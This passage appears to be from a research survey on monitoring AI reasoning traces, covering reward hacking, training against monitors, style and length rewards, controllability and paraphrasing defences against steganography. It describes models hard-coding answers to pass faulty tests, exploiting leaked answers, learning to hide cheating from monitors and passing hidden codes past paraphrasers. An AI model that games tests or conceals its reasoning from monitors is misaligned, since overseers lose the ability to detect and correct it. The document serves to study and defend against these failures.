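A model can also pick up a bad habit from the traces it is trained on. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini coding problems that each included an incorrect test. A system prompt urged it to pass the tests even if that meant writing a special case for the wrong one, and it did so in 28% of attempts. The researchers kept only the 146 honest programs and fine-tuned the model on them and their traces, with the system prompt removed. The fine-tuned model cheated more often than the original on problems of the same kind. When the researchers left the prompt in place during fine-tuning, cheating decreased.

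Half of the traces mentioned the test cases, and 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, although every program was honest. Fine-tuning on these traces with the prompt removed probably taught the model to think about the tests without any encouragement. The researchers did not train a version on the programs alone, which would have tested this explanation directly. They observed the effect only in this coding task and a multiple-choice variant of it, and they doubt that it is why frontier models cheat today. Still, a trace isn't safe to train on just because a filter approved its output. Leaving out the trace may not be enough either. *A quick list of reward hacking interventions* warns that a tendency to cheat may pass from one model to another through training data, particularly when both come from the same base model.

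### Choosing checkpoints and revising the training

A monitor can influence a model's final weights without changing the training data. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. If they release the checkpoint that the monitor flagged least, they are using the monitor to select the weights.

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that using a detector only to reject models is much safer than training on it. In its main example, one training idea in ten produces an aligned model, one with the intended aims. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If a developer tries 100 ideas at random and discards every model that fails, about 9 aligned and 9 misaligned models remain, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead penalises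 the model during training for failing the test, and a small change to the weights is enough to pass it, the chance probably stays near 10%, because the penalty mostly turns detectable misalignment into undetectable misalignment.

The advantage depends on the quality of the test and on how often training works. If one idea in a hundred works and aligned models are only twice as likely as misaligned ones to pass, selection raises the chance of alignment from 1% to about 2%. A commenter on the post added that the ideas are probably correlated, so either many work or hardly any do. Checkpoints from one run are even more closely related because they share most of their training.

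The post also concedes that developers don't normally sample at random, but use earlier scores to decide what to try next. If a developer sees many flags and keeps changing the data or the reward and retraining until the flags fall, the monitor is guiding a search. People can make far fewer adjustments than an algorithm, but they may still arrive at a model that misbehaves where the monitor can't see it. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, rejects a sharp division between measures for training and measures for validation. It argues that some measures are more useful in training and others when held back for validation.

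Zhou and Tao's experiments give a reason to distrust the flag rate as a guide. With one version of their penalty for settling on an answer early, a developer who chose the run with the lowest average suspicion score would have picked the one with the most cheating. That run scored 0.020, and hacks made up 93% of its final programs. The other two runs scored 0.127 and 0.154, and hacks made up 13% or less of their final programs. All three runs had trained on the score, so a monitor not used in training might have ranked them better.

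A low flag rate can also result from a measurement error. Zhou and Tao tested a probe that had separated cheats from honest programs fairly well before training. During training, their code applied the probe at a different point in the text, after an extra question about honesty, and its score was close to zero from the first recorded step. At least 95% of the final programs in those runs were hacks.

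Keeping a second monitor in reserve is of limited help, because training against one monitor can also make others less accurate. After some of Wong and colleagues' models had trained against one language-model judge, its accuracy fell by 43%, and that of three other judges not used in the training fell by 30 to 34%. Measuring the behaviour without a monitor is a stronger check. Zhou and Tao, for example, ran programs on hidden tests.

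### A borderline case: GRIFT

Gradient Fingerprint (GRIFT) rejects suspicious traces without adding anything to a reward function, but it does so to choose fine-tuning data. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, designed it to detect cheating that leaves a plausible trace, such as a few lines of algebra ending in an answer the model took from the prompt.

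For each trace, GRIFT computes the gradient, the weight change that would make the trace more likely. The researchers hypothesize that solving a problem and using a leaked answer produce different gradients even when the texts look alike. To keep the computation manageable, they select the five layers whose internal representations differ most from those of the previous layer. They attach a small set of extra weights to each and compute the gradient for only those weights. A random projection then compresses the result into a shorter list of numbers, called the fingerprint.

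A clustering algorithm then divides the fingerprints into two groups. An expert inspects the 16 traces closest to the centre of each group and labels the group as cheating or honest. Strong language models served as the expert in the experiments. Every other trace gets a score based on its distance from the two centres.

In the maths and coding tests, the prompt contained a leaked answer. The logic test was multiple choice, so the model could be right by guessing. GRIFT reached an F1 of around 80% on coding and logic. A monitor that read the trace scored about 10% on coding and 40% on logic. TRACE, which measures how early in a trace the model can give a successful answer, scored about 60% on both.

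For the suppression experiments, the researchers stopped reinforcement learning after cheating had appeared but before it became dominant. They sampled new attempts from that model, kept those with correct answers, used a detection method to remove suspected cheats, and fine-tuned the model on the rest. The table gives accuracy in per cent. "True" accuracy on maths and coding counts only answers that stay correct when the researchers replace the leaked answer with a wrong one.

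| Training | Maths, true | Maths, with leak | Coding, true | Coding, with leak | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30.5 | 42.0 | 19.6 | 49.5 | 45.6 |
| Random selection | 32.0 | 45.8 | 15.9 | 54.6 | 48.3 |
| TRACE | 35.0 | 47.1 | 15.4 | 67.2 | 50.4 |
| GRIFT | 37.1 | 45.7 | 23.3 | 32.8 | 53.5 |
| Reinforcement learning with loophole | 5.7 | 67.9 | 16.2 | 81.9 | 44.3 |
| Reinforcement learning without loophole | 48.4 | – | 36.5 | – | – |

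The coding result is the most convincing, since true accuracy rose while accuracy with the leak fell by a third. On maths, accuracy with the leak rose from 42.0% to 45.7%, but the gap between it and true accuracy narrowed from 11.5 to 8.6 points, so the model may have relied on the leak somewhat less. GRIFT's selection was also imperfect, since 12% of the maths attempts it kept failed the test with the wrong answer, compared with 29% of those TRACE kept.

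GRIFT doesn't reward reassuring wording, which removes the most direct reason for a model to write innocent-looking traces. But the model is still fine-tuned on the selected traces, and a cheat whose gradient resembles that of honest work passes the filter. Wang and colleagues filtered only once. If a developer repeated the procedure, the cheats that GRIFT misses would make up a growing share of the remaining cheating, as in the worked example. Wong and colleagues' probe results suggest that selection is less likely than a penalty to teach a model new ways to disguise its internal activity. The GRIFT results measure accuracy, so they don't show whether a monitor could read the new model's traces any better.

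The method also has to be applied early in training. Its accuracy dropped once more than 90% of attempts were cheats, because the clustering algorithm tends to form groups of similar size.

### Costs, and monitoring in use

A developer who uses verdicts only to reject outputs, and never in training, makes users wait longer and uses more computation. The monitor can't give a final verdict until the model has finished, and each redraw adds another full attempt. In the worked example, redrawing adds less than 3% to the number of attempts, while best-of-four quadruples it. For an agent, the monitor has to check each consequential action before the agent takes it, because rejecting a report afterwards doesn't recall an email or restore a deleted file.

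False alarms use up reviewers' time. In the example they account for 98 of the 273 rejections, or 36%. At a million outputs a day, reviewers would receive 27,300 cases, 9,800 of them false alarms. If misbehaviour were ten times rarer and the monitor equally accurate, 85% of the rejections would be false alarms. A higher threshold would reduce the workload but let more misbehaviour through. Developers can also give the monitor more computation. Guan and colleagues found that this often improved a weak monitor, and that the improvement was steeper when the monitor could read the trace. Asking the model follow-up questions and giving the monitor the new traces also helped.

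Rejecting outputs also leaves the misbehaviour in the model's weights. The model in the example still misbehaves in 2% of its attempts, and anyone who runs it without the monitor gets those outputs too.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, recommends monitoring as one safeguard among several. It says that monitoring traces has helped identify reward hacking and scheming, and may also help against attackers who hide instructions in material the model reads. But it warns that monitoring traces will miss harms that don't require complex reasoning.

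OpenAI generally gives its monitors the entire record of a model's work, including the trace, tool calls and final answer, according to Guan and colleagues. This gave the best results in their tests, and they expect to continue with it as long as traces remain monitorable. A filter can't keep traces monitorable, and a decline like GPT-6 Astra's weakens the filter even if no verdict enters training. If the model in the example misbehaved just as often but stated only half of its misbehavior, the same monitor would let through 85 bad outputs in 10,000 attempts instead of 25.

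## Training only the style of the trace

To make a muddled trace easier to read, a developer has to change how the model writes, which a monitor that rejects outputs can't do. Style-only training uses a signal that depends on the form of the trace (its language, grammar, layout or length) and not on its content.

A developer can train the style of the trace before or during reinforcement learning. To train it before, the developer rewrites a collection of traces in the preferred style and fine-tunes the model on them. This only sets a starting point, and the model may drift away from it later if another way of writing earns more task reward. To train it during reinforcement learning, the developer adds a style reward to the task reward. This holds the style in place by applying pressure at every step, but it also gives the model many chances to find a flaw in how the developer measures style.

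### Why a rule about form leaves room for the truth

A rule to write in one language doesn't conflict with the task reward, because any truthful trace that mixes languages can be translated into one language and remain equally truthful. A program that counts English words will score "I'll hard-code the expected answer" the same way as any other English sentence.

This holds only if the measure ignores content. A word counter does, but a language model that rates traces for clarity or professional tone may give a lower score to a trace that admits cheating. In fine-tuning, the risk is that the rewriter removes stray remarks about the tests while tidying the traces, so the model learns from traces without such remarks.

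### DeepSeek-R1 and its language reward

The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The company's report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), also describes an experimental predecessor, R1-Zero. DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between the right tags, and placed no other constraint on the trace. R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its traces were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

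For R1, DeepSeek used both kinds of style training. Human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's traces in a conversational style. A language model rewrote more of them in the same style, translating the reasoning into the language of the question, and people checked the results. DeepSeek then fine-tuned the model on a few thousand of these traces before reinforcement learning. R1-Zero had tended to write "we" or to avoid first-person pronouns, while R1 more often wrote "I". DeepSeek made this change mainly for commercial reasons, since users find first-person reasoning more engaging. The company acknowledges that the style may lead to unwarranted trust.

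During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward:

R_language = words in the target language / all words in the trace

A 1,000-word trace with 80 words in another language scores 0.92. If a correct answer earns one point, mixing in those words increases the total reward on average only when it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than eight percentage points. If the gain is smaller, the model earns more by sticking to one language and getting a few more answers wrong. DeepSeek found that the language reward slightly reduced performance, but kept it because people preferred the more readable traces.

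Some of R1's training went beyond style. For a later round of fine-tuning, DeepSeek discarded traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. Excluding code affects more than layout, because a monitor of coding tasks would need to see a draft of a cheating program. Another guideline required the model to begin by working out the user's situation and unstated needs, which prescribes content. In the second round of reinforcement learning, a safety grader judged the whole response, including the trace. R1 therefore can't show how style-only training affects monitorability.

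### Language rewards since R1

OpenAI has taken a different approach. Its *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* restates the company's policy against direct optimization pressure on traces, which would rule out style rewards as well as penalties on content.

Other researchers have tried stricter language rewards, mainly so that models reason in the user's language. *Think Natively* (2025) describes M-Thinker, a method that gives a reward of 0 if the trace and the answer are both entirely in the language of the question, and −1 otherwise. A second reward encourages the trace to match an English trace used as a teacher.

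M-Thinker training increased language mixing, which the rule was meant to prevent. In *AdaMame* (2026), which used a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 57% of the original model's traces contained more than one language. The share was 49% with a change to the prompt alone, 70% after one round of M-Thinker training and 82% after two. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) suggests that the second reward favours the model's stronger reasoning patterns in English and Chinese, so the model keeps using them and adds enough words of the required language to pass a coarse language detector.

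A finer measure makes this trick harder. *AdaMame* points out that if the check identifies only the dominant language, a trace can mix languages and still get a perfect consistency score. Its alternative is the harmonic mean of the share of lines and the share of words that pass. A trace in which 90% of the lines and 60% of the words pass would score 0.72.

Mixed languages are a fairly mild problem for monitoring, because a monitor that can process both languages can still follow the text. More generally, a model can also game a style reward, so a high style score doesn't guarantee that the trace has the intended style.

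A one-language rule may also forbid switches that help. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (Lin and Jurgens, 2026) analysed more than 80,000 traces. Reasoning mostly in English, switching languages accurately and using a more even mix of languages were all associated with correct answers, while dense switching was associated with wrong ones. These are only associations, and hard questions could cause both the dense switching and the errors. Still, a rule against dense switching alone might keep most of the readability and reduce accuracy less than a one-language rule would.

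### How unreadable traces become without style training

Style training is worth doing only if traces would otherwise be hard to read, and some of the evidence that they would be has proved weak. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, a 2025 study by a researcher who writes as Jozdien, gave R1's traces an average illegibility score of 4.3 and found that some were complete gibberish. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist re-ran the experiment with the same code but with a different company hosting the model. Both experiments used 100 science questions, three attempts at each, and GPT-4o as the judge.

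The average score fell to 2.3, and the share of traces scoring 7 or more fell from 20% to zero. R1 also answered 40.5% of questions correctly, up from 36.6%, so the first host was probably running a faulty copy. Jozdien agreed that the re-run undermined some of the paper's claims. Even the original result would have been weak evidence about output-only grading, because DeepSeek had trained R1's style.

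Evidence from models without style training is more limited. R1-Zero mixed languages, and OpenAI's o3 used odd words such as "marinade" and "watchers", as *Exploring reinforcement learning effects on chain of thought* notes. But average monitorability rose early in o3's reinforcement learning, so strange vocabulary doesn't necessarily prevent monitoring.

In the same project, researchers tried to make small models produce illegible reasoning. They raised the sampling temperature to 1.5, which makes word choice more random, and added a reward for unpredictable text. On school maths problems, the models wrote more and more nonsense while their accuracy held steady or improved. At a temperature of 1.3, or without the extra reward, they wrote little or none. In another test, models rewarded for diverging from their original behaviour often reasoned normally and then added long strings of meaningless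 characters.

In nearly all these cases the gibberish was padding and the useful reasoning stayed readable. One commenter expects that models trained for longer would learn to make some use of the gibberish because it is there. The experiments were too short and the models too small to rule that out.

A readable trace can still be unfaithful, and style training can't fix that. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) quotes Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, who doubts that reinforcement learning gives models any incentive to write faithful traces. If he is right, a trace can follow every rule of grammar and language and still have little to do with how the model reached its answer.

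### Length penalties

A length limit is also a rule about form, but an already concise trace can't become much shorter without losing content.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, measured the loss. They trained GPT-OSS-120B on graduate-level science questions, making eight attempts at each, with the reward

r = c − g × clip[(ℓ − ℓ_med) / (ℓ_max − ℓ_med)].

Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, ℓ is the length of the attempt, and ℓ_med and ℓ_max are the median and maximum lengths in the group. The clip keeps the penalty between 0 and 1. The switch g is 1 only if all eight attempts are correct, so the penalty applies only to questions the model answers reliably.

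Suppose all eight attempts are correct, with a median length of 600 tokens and a maximum of 1,000. Attempts of up to 600 tokens get the full point, an 800-token attempt gets half a point, and a 1,000-token attempt gets nothing. Above the median, a 20-token sentence lowers the score by 0.05 points. A sentence admitting to a shortcut lowers it as much as any other sentence of that length but doesn't help make the answer correct. The model therefore scores higher by leaving it out, even though the reward doesn't penalise admissions specifically.

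A language model scored the traces from 0 to 4 for legibility and coverage, and the monitorability score in the table is the geometric mean of those two scores. GPQA-Diamond contains difficult science questions, AIME contains competition mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro contains questions from many subjects.

| Test | Measure | Before | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Monitorability score | 3.794 | 3.617 | 3.480 |
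| | Accuracy | 50.4% | 46.5% | 44.3% |
| AIME | Monitorability score | 3.869 | 3.734 | 3.628 |
| | Accuracy | 77.9% | 60.8% | 58.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | Monitorability score | 3.958 | 3.910 | 3.872 |
| | Accuracy | 78.6% | 76.7% | 75.5% |

The final GPQA-Diamond average is close to 3.46, the score a perfectly legible trace with a coverage of 3 would get. AIME accuracy fell by 19 percentage points, though Anwar and colleagues call the effect on performance slight. Applying the penalty only to questions the model already answered reliably did not prevent a loss of performance on harder problems outside the training set.

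The fall in the monitorability score looks small next to the cut in length. In a related test on GPQA questions, the median trace shrank by two thirds, from 681 tokens to 230. It is doubtful that the penalty mostly removed padding, because that should have sharply raised the share of passages that noticeably changed the probability of the model's final answer. The measured share was about 29% before compression and 26% after it, a difference within the margin of error.

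The monitorability score was measured on ordinary exam questions, so it doesn't directly show whether a monitor would miss more misbehaviour. The drop in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability, mostly due to shorter traces, suggests that a monitor might. Anwar and colleagues recovered part of the lost score by rewarding traces that predict the output, though this made the traces somewhat longer.

Tighter limits can nearly eliminate the reasoning. *Exploring reinforcement learning effects on chain of thought* trained a seven-billion-parameter model with a target of 50 tokens on every problem. The model learned to hit 50 tokens exactly and mostly stopped doing useful reasoning in its trace. Lowering the target gradually to 200 tokens or fewer left the text generally legible, but accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%. The model also tended to plan in the trace and do the calculations in its output,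 where a monitor that reads only the trace wouldn't see them.

Forcing a model to write more can also backfire. A commenter on that work was training a four-billion-parameter model on forecasting questions and noticed that its traces were getting shorter. To stop this, the commenter penalised traces much shorter or longer than about 1,000 tokens, and the model began padding them with garbled language. The logs no longer exist, so this is only an anecdote, but it fits the idea that a model will pad its trace when it has nothing useful to add.

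### Whether style training teaches models to control their traces

Style training might also raise controllability, a model's ability to shape its trace on request. OpenAI tested 13 models older than Astra by pairing questions and coding tasks with instructions about the trace, such as avoiding a keyword. The models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time, and their traces often included remarks about failing to comply.

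Larger models complied somewhat more often, and telling models that a monitor would read the trace raised compliance slightly. Compliance fell with longer reasoning, and reinforcement learning cut one seven-billion-parameter model's compliance score more than tenfold. OpenAI found these results reassuring at the time, but Astra complied much more often, so the results are a poor guide to newer models.

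In *Fine-tuning CoT controllability*, a study for the evaluation organisation METR, Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) tested how much training it takes to make models better at following instructions about their reasoning traces. Nishimura-Gasparian collected ordinary traces from four open-weight models and edited them to fit an instruction, for example by capitalising every letter, deleting the commas or translating the text. Fine-tuning on just 240 of these edited traces, with their instructions, raised average compliance with a separate set of instructions from 2.9% to 8.8%. Some of the largest gains were in avoiding specified words, which could help a model conceal something.

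This resembles the fine-tuning that DeepSeek did, but the models learned to change style according to the prompt. R1's examples were all written in much the same style, so they gave the model little practice in changing style on request. Fine-tuning on a single style should therefore teach less control, although that remains untested.

The compression experiment is more direct evidence, because the length penalty involved no instructions about style. Compliance rose from 3.2% to 9.1% after 200 steps, partly because a shorter trace has fewer opportunities to break a rule. When Anwar and colleagues corrected for length, using a relationship earlier work had found in other models, compliance still rose to 6.1%, about double the original rate. So at least one kind of style reward seems to increase controllability, though they checked only one model on one set of questions.

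Models that are better at controlling style are not necessarily better at hiding things. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) compared 12 models on eight kinds of instruction. Models that were good at one task involving added or restyled text, such as numbering sentences or writing in Spanish, tended to be good at the other tasks of that kind (average correlation 0.61) but slightly worse at leaving things out (average correlation −0.29). Control over style mostly went with higher monitorability, while control over omission sometimes went with lower.

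These correlations are across different models, so they don't show what happens when a developer trains the style of one model's traces. Nishimura-Gasparian's fine-tuning improved some skills of both kinds.

Van Deventer and colleagues also found that low controllability is partly due to how traces begin. Qwen3-32B gave "Okay" a probability of more than 99% as the first word, even when the instructions required a different one. Banning "Okay" and "Alright" as openings raised average compliance from 8% to 25%, and adding an example to the prompt as well raised it to 49%. These models could already control much of their style once they got past the first word. Style training that changes a model's usual opening might therefore let the model use control it already has, even if the developer only intended to make the traces more readable.

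### Teaching a model that its reasoning should look presentable

A comment on Redwood Research's review of accidental trace grading raises a different objection, that fine-tuning on traces could teach a model that its reasoning should look nice, even if the traces came from a perfectly monitorable model. The model might then leave out misaligned thoughts it would otherwise have written down. This is plausible because style and content are correlated in ordinary writing. For example, polished prose written for customers rarely includes plans to cheat.

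The commenter is unsure how much this matters, but guesses that it matters little if the fine-tuning comes before reinforcement learning and doesn't make the model more broadly misaligned. Without example traces, a model might start from the style of its ordinary answers, which may be no more candid.

Nishimura-Gasparian's experiment offers some indirect support for the objection. The original traces came from prompts with no style instruction and were edited afterwards, so the training examples never discussed such an instruction. After fine-tuning, the models generally discussed style instructions less often in their traces, apparently because the examples contained no such remarks, since no reward had penalised them. But the instructions concerned harmless matters such as commas and capital letters, so the result doesn't show that a model would also stop mentioning cheating.

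To test this directly, researchers could take one set of traces, including some that mention shortcuts, and fine-tune one copy of a model on the originals and another on restyled versions. They would then give both copies the same reinforcement learning in an environment with a loophole and compare how often each copy's traces mentioned the loophole when the copy used it. Until then, developers who restyle traces can check that the new versions keep the awkward remarks in the originals, because a filter for correct answers and readable formatting won't detect their removal.

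## Paraphrasing the trace

A model trained with a style reward still chooses its own wording, so it can find its own way to comply. With paraphrasing, a second model, the paraphraser, rewrites the trace in other words while keeping its meaning, and the first model continues from the rewritten version. This should disrupt a private code that depends on exact wording but leave ordinary reasoning intact.

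### Three places to put a paraphraser

The system divides the trace into parts, such as paragraphs. The model writes the first part, c₁, and the paraphraser rewrites it as c₁′. The system replaces c₁ with c₁′ before the model writes the second part. It must discard the internal state the model built up while writing c₁, or the original wording could still affect what follows. Finally, the model writes its output, o, from the question, q, and the rewritten trace, c′. A version that takes less compute rewrites the whole trace once, just before the output, but a code in the original wording could still help the model while it writes the trace.

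A developer can add the paraphraser to a deployed model. Because the weights are fixed, the model can't learn to get around the paraphraser.

The developer can also put the paraphraser inside the reinforcement-learning loop. For an attempt whose reward is A above the group's average, training moves the weights in the direction

A × [Σᵢ ∇log π(cᵢ | q, c₁′, …, cᵢ₋₁′) + ∇log π(o | q, c′)].

The gradient reaches the model's original words and its output. The rewritten words appear only as context, because a paraphraser with frozen weights wrote them. The model therefore becomes more likely to write whatever leads to a high reward after rewriting.

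Finally, the developer can paraphrase finished traces and use them as fine-tuning data. Training then follows

∇log π(c′ | q) + ∇log π(o | q, c′),

so the gradient reaches the rewritten words and the output but never the original trace. The fine-tuned model writes its own traces in the paraphraser's manner, and nothing rewrites them afterwards. If reinforcement learning follows, a code could still develop.

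### What rewriting can remove

Let M be a hidden message, X the trace that carries it and Y the rewritten trace. If the paraphraser knows about M only through X, then

I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; X).

I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. The formula is the data-processing inequality. Processing a text can't add information about something the processor knows only from that text, so rewriting can only reduce the hidden information or leave it unchanged.

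How much paraphrasing removes depends on how the paraphraser chooses its words. Suppose one bit of M depends on which of two equivalent phrases the model used. A paraphraser that always writes the same phrase removes the whole bit, and so does one that picks a phrase by tossing a coin. If the paraphraser swaps the phrases a quarter of the time, 0.19 bits remain. If it swaps them every time, the full bit remains, because a reader who knows this can swap them back. A useful paraphraser has to standardise or randomise the wording, and changing a lot of words doesn't guarantee either.

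Information carried by the trace's meaning can survive paraphrasing. If an ideal paraphraser chooses its words from the meaning S alone, the inequality gives I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; S), which allows everything S reveals about M to remain. A paraphraser that removed this information would have failed to preserve the meaning.

The inequality also doesn't account for who can understand the information. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the information in a text from the part that a given reader can use. (Steganography means hiding a message in ordinary-looking text.) Translating a French trace into English adds no information, but it helps a monitor that reads only English. A paraphraser can likewise make a trace easier to monitor even though it can't add information.

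### Testing the defence against strong codes

Paraphrasing as a defence against encoded reasoning goes back to *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023). Roger and Greenblatt had no naturally occurring case of encoded reasoning to study, since earlier work had found that models of the time were insensitive to the exact phrasing of their reasoning on maths and logic problems. So they first showed that a model could learn to use a code. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo to agree with a user's political views, which it had to infer from an indirect biography. It matched the user's views 54% of the time with no intermediate step and 80% with a step hidden in innocuous wording. A control model that used the same wording at random showed no improvement.

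To test paraphrasing, the researchers wrote encoders and decoders as programs that could call language models freely. An encoder answered a question while hiding a random string of n bits in the answer. The paraphraser rewrote the answer, and a decoder tried to recover the string. The programs could use secrets agreed in advance and long hidden calculations, which a model working alone probably couldn't. So if the programs can get only a few bits past the paraphraser, a model should get fewer.

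Roger and Greenblatt estimated the capacity of this channel from f, the share of strings that the decoder recovered perfectly:

C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂[(2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f)].

A 30-bit string that arrives intact 5% of the time counts as about 1.2 bits. The formula treats every imperfect recovery as a total loss, so it can underestimate the capacity, but two other estimates gave similar results.

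Several choices made the paraphraser effective. It was weaker than the model whose reasoning it rewrote (in most cases, GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrote GPT-4's reasoning), so it was less likely to decipher a code and preserve it. Random sampling varied its wording. In the stricter version, it also received the question and instructions to keep only what was relevant to answering it. A separate check penalised suspicious-looking answers.

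Before rewriting, some schemes hid several bits in each answer without visibly lowering its quality. After rewriting, almost all of them got fewer than 2 bits through, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. Only the schemes that damaged the answers most got more than one bit through. The suspicion check was less reliable, since one scheme that tested its answers against the check still got 2 bits through on average.

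Roger and Greenblatt concluded that limiting hidden information to 3 bits per kilobyte would make encoded reasoning mostly useless. Traces have since become much longer, but at that rate a 10,000-word trace of about 60 kilobytes could still carry only 180 bits, which is very little for working out a plan. However, one bit is enough to signal whether to carry out a plan, and Anwar and colleagues point out that a single bit can matter a great deal if a decision depends on it. The result is therefore better evidence against long hidden reasoning than against a hidden signal.

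Roger and Greenblatt also assumed that a developer would freeze the main model and then train the paraphraser against it, so their test excluded schemes that exploit one paraphraser's particular weaknesses. When a paraphraser is used during reinforcement learning, it is instead frozen and the model adapts to it.

### Training against the paraphraser

Schulz (2025) argues in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* that this arrangement rewards the model for staying understandable, even though no grader scores its style. If the model's language drifts until the paraphraser can't follow it, the rewritten trace loses its meaning and the model loses reward.

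But the same reward favours any code that survives rewriting. Schulz cites an experiment in which Mathew and colleagues explicitly trained two models to pass information to each other past a paraphraser. With enough training the models succeeded, so a fixed paraphraser can be beaten. The experiment doesn't show whether ordinary training on maths or programming would produce such a code, since there the model gains from a code only if it helps with the task.

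Paraphrasing the trace doesn't stop conditional spillover from output penalties either, because the reward still multiplies the gradient of the original trace in the formula for the loop. Schulz describes a version of the "mind and face" design with a frozen paraphraser between the two models, but the mind would still get more reward for traces whose meaning leads to a clean output.

Schulz also suggests training without a paraphraser and adding one only at deployment. If performance doesn't drop, that is some evidence that the model isn't relying on a code. A developer could also train with one paraphraser and deploy a very different one, in the hope that any code learned in training works only with the first. These are mostly proposals, and Schulz notes that few techniques for preventing encoded reasoning have been tested empirically.

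### The Claude 3.7 Sonnet experiment

Roger returned to the question in 2025, this time with a reasoning model. Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* tests whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet had learned to hide useful information in the wording of its traces. The experiment started from 10,000 traces in which an early checkpoint of the model had reached correct answers to maths problems.

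Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote the traces, with random sampling and instructions to follow certain standard forms. Roger dropped the roughly 10% of traces whose rewritten versions were more than 25% longer or shorter than the originals. He then fine-tuned the base model of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the version from before reasoning training, on the rewritten traces, and fine-tuned another copy on the originals. If the original wording carried a code that the model needed, the copy trained on rewritten traces should have done worse.

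The two copies had very similar accuracy on 1,500 attempts at questions from MATH, a standard set of competition problems. Smaller base models did much worse overall, but their accuracy again depended little on which traces they had learned from. Accuracy was lower when the paraphraser worked on the traces in separate chunks, which made their style less consistent.

Further runs with one of the smaller models tested whether the content of the traces mattered. Fine-tuning on empty traces gave poor results, and so did fine-tuning the model to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering. The traces therefore did more than give the model extra room to compute. Deleting 20% of the words at random was less informative. It hurt accuracy badly, but equally for original and rewritten traces, which suggests that the model simply struggled to learn from damaged text.

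Anthropic concludes that encoded reasoning plays no significant role in this checkpoint's performance on MATH. That is reasonable, but the comparison could miss a small effect, because with 1,500 attempts each accuracy figure has a standard error of about one percentage point. If the paraphraser broke only a fifth of the links between wording and hidden content, a code's true contribution could also be five times the measured gap. Even so, a large contribution would have been hard to miss. The result covers only one kind of problem, on which the model had no obvious reason to conceal anything.

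Roger tested paraphrasing on fine-tuning data partly because paraphrasing the trace while the model was reasoning gave confusing results. In an exploratory run, asking the model to split its thoughts into blocks cut its accuracy on MATH by 7%, before any paraphrasing. A drop in accuracy during live paraphrasing could mean that the paraphraser disrupted a code in the trace or that the interruptions distracted the model.

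### Later tests

Anthropic has continued to look for encoded reasoning in newer models. Anwar and colleagues cite its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 and say no other frontier developer has publicly reported such evaluations. They also explain why the fine-tuning comparison is hard to interpret. Two equally accurate copies could mean that there was no code, that the code survived rewriting, or that the base model failed to learn it from the examples. A gap in accuracy could mean that the paraphraser deleted legitimate steps or wrote in a style that was harder to learn.

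The paraphrase test that Liu and colleagues use needs no retraining. If p is the probability of the model's original answer after its own trace and p′ its probability after a paraphrase, their paraphrasability score is

(log p′ − log p) / −(log p′ + log p).

A score near 0 means the wording hardly matters, and a score near −1 means the paraphrase made the answer far less likely. They tested the score on a seven-billion-parameter model that they had fine-tuned to reason in code. The score was lower after fine-tuning than before, and a different paraphraser gave similar results. On one task, though, the signal was clearest early in fine-tuning and faded later, so a developer who checked only the final model could have missed it.

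The score also exaggerates small changes when the model is nearly certain of its answer. A fall in probability from 99% to 97% scores −0.50, while a fall from 90% to 30% scores −0.84. Comparing a model with its own earlier checkpoints is therefore safer than setting one threshold for every model.

A direct attempt to produce hidden reasoning mostly failed. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) used reinforcement learning on Qwen3-235B to see whether its reasoning about one maths question could secretly help it with another. It tested for this by deleting the reasoning about the first question or replacing it with random text, then checking whether accuracy on the second question fell. Under every reward tried, the model learned to game the reward instead of hiding useful work. In a simpler setting with one question, it did learn to use some ordinary-looking words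 as private signals.

Anwar and colleagues trained the paraphraser itself, an idea Roger and Greenblatt had left for future work. They first trained a model to use private codewords in a puzzle about coin flips. Its traces raised its own accuracy by 52 percentage points, but a comparable model without the codebook gained only about 4 points from them. They call this difference the steganographic gap. Then they trained a three-billion-parameter paraphraser to shrink the gap, penalizing it whenever its rewriting changed the first model's answer. The gap nearly disappeared, mainly because the second model could now use the traces too. A paraphraser trained only to preserve answers and support the task didn't achieve this. The paraphraser trained to shrink the gap was in effect translating the code, which is more useful to a monitor than destroying it. But the puzzle was tiny, and the training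 needed a task with known answers on which the two models could be compared.

### Motives the model never wrote down

Paraphrasing addresses information encoded in a trace's wording, but not reasoning the trace omits. Suppose a model adds a special case to a program to pass a faulty test, but writes in its trace only that the function needs another branch. Every faithful paraphrase will omit the motive too, because a paraphraser could add it only by guessing.

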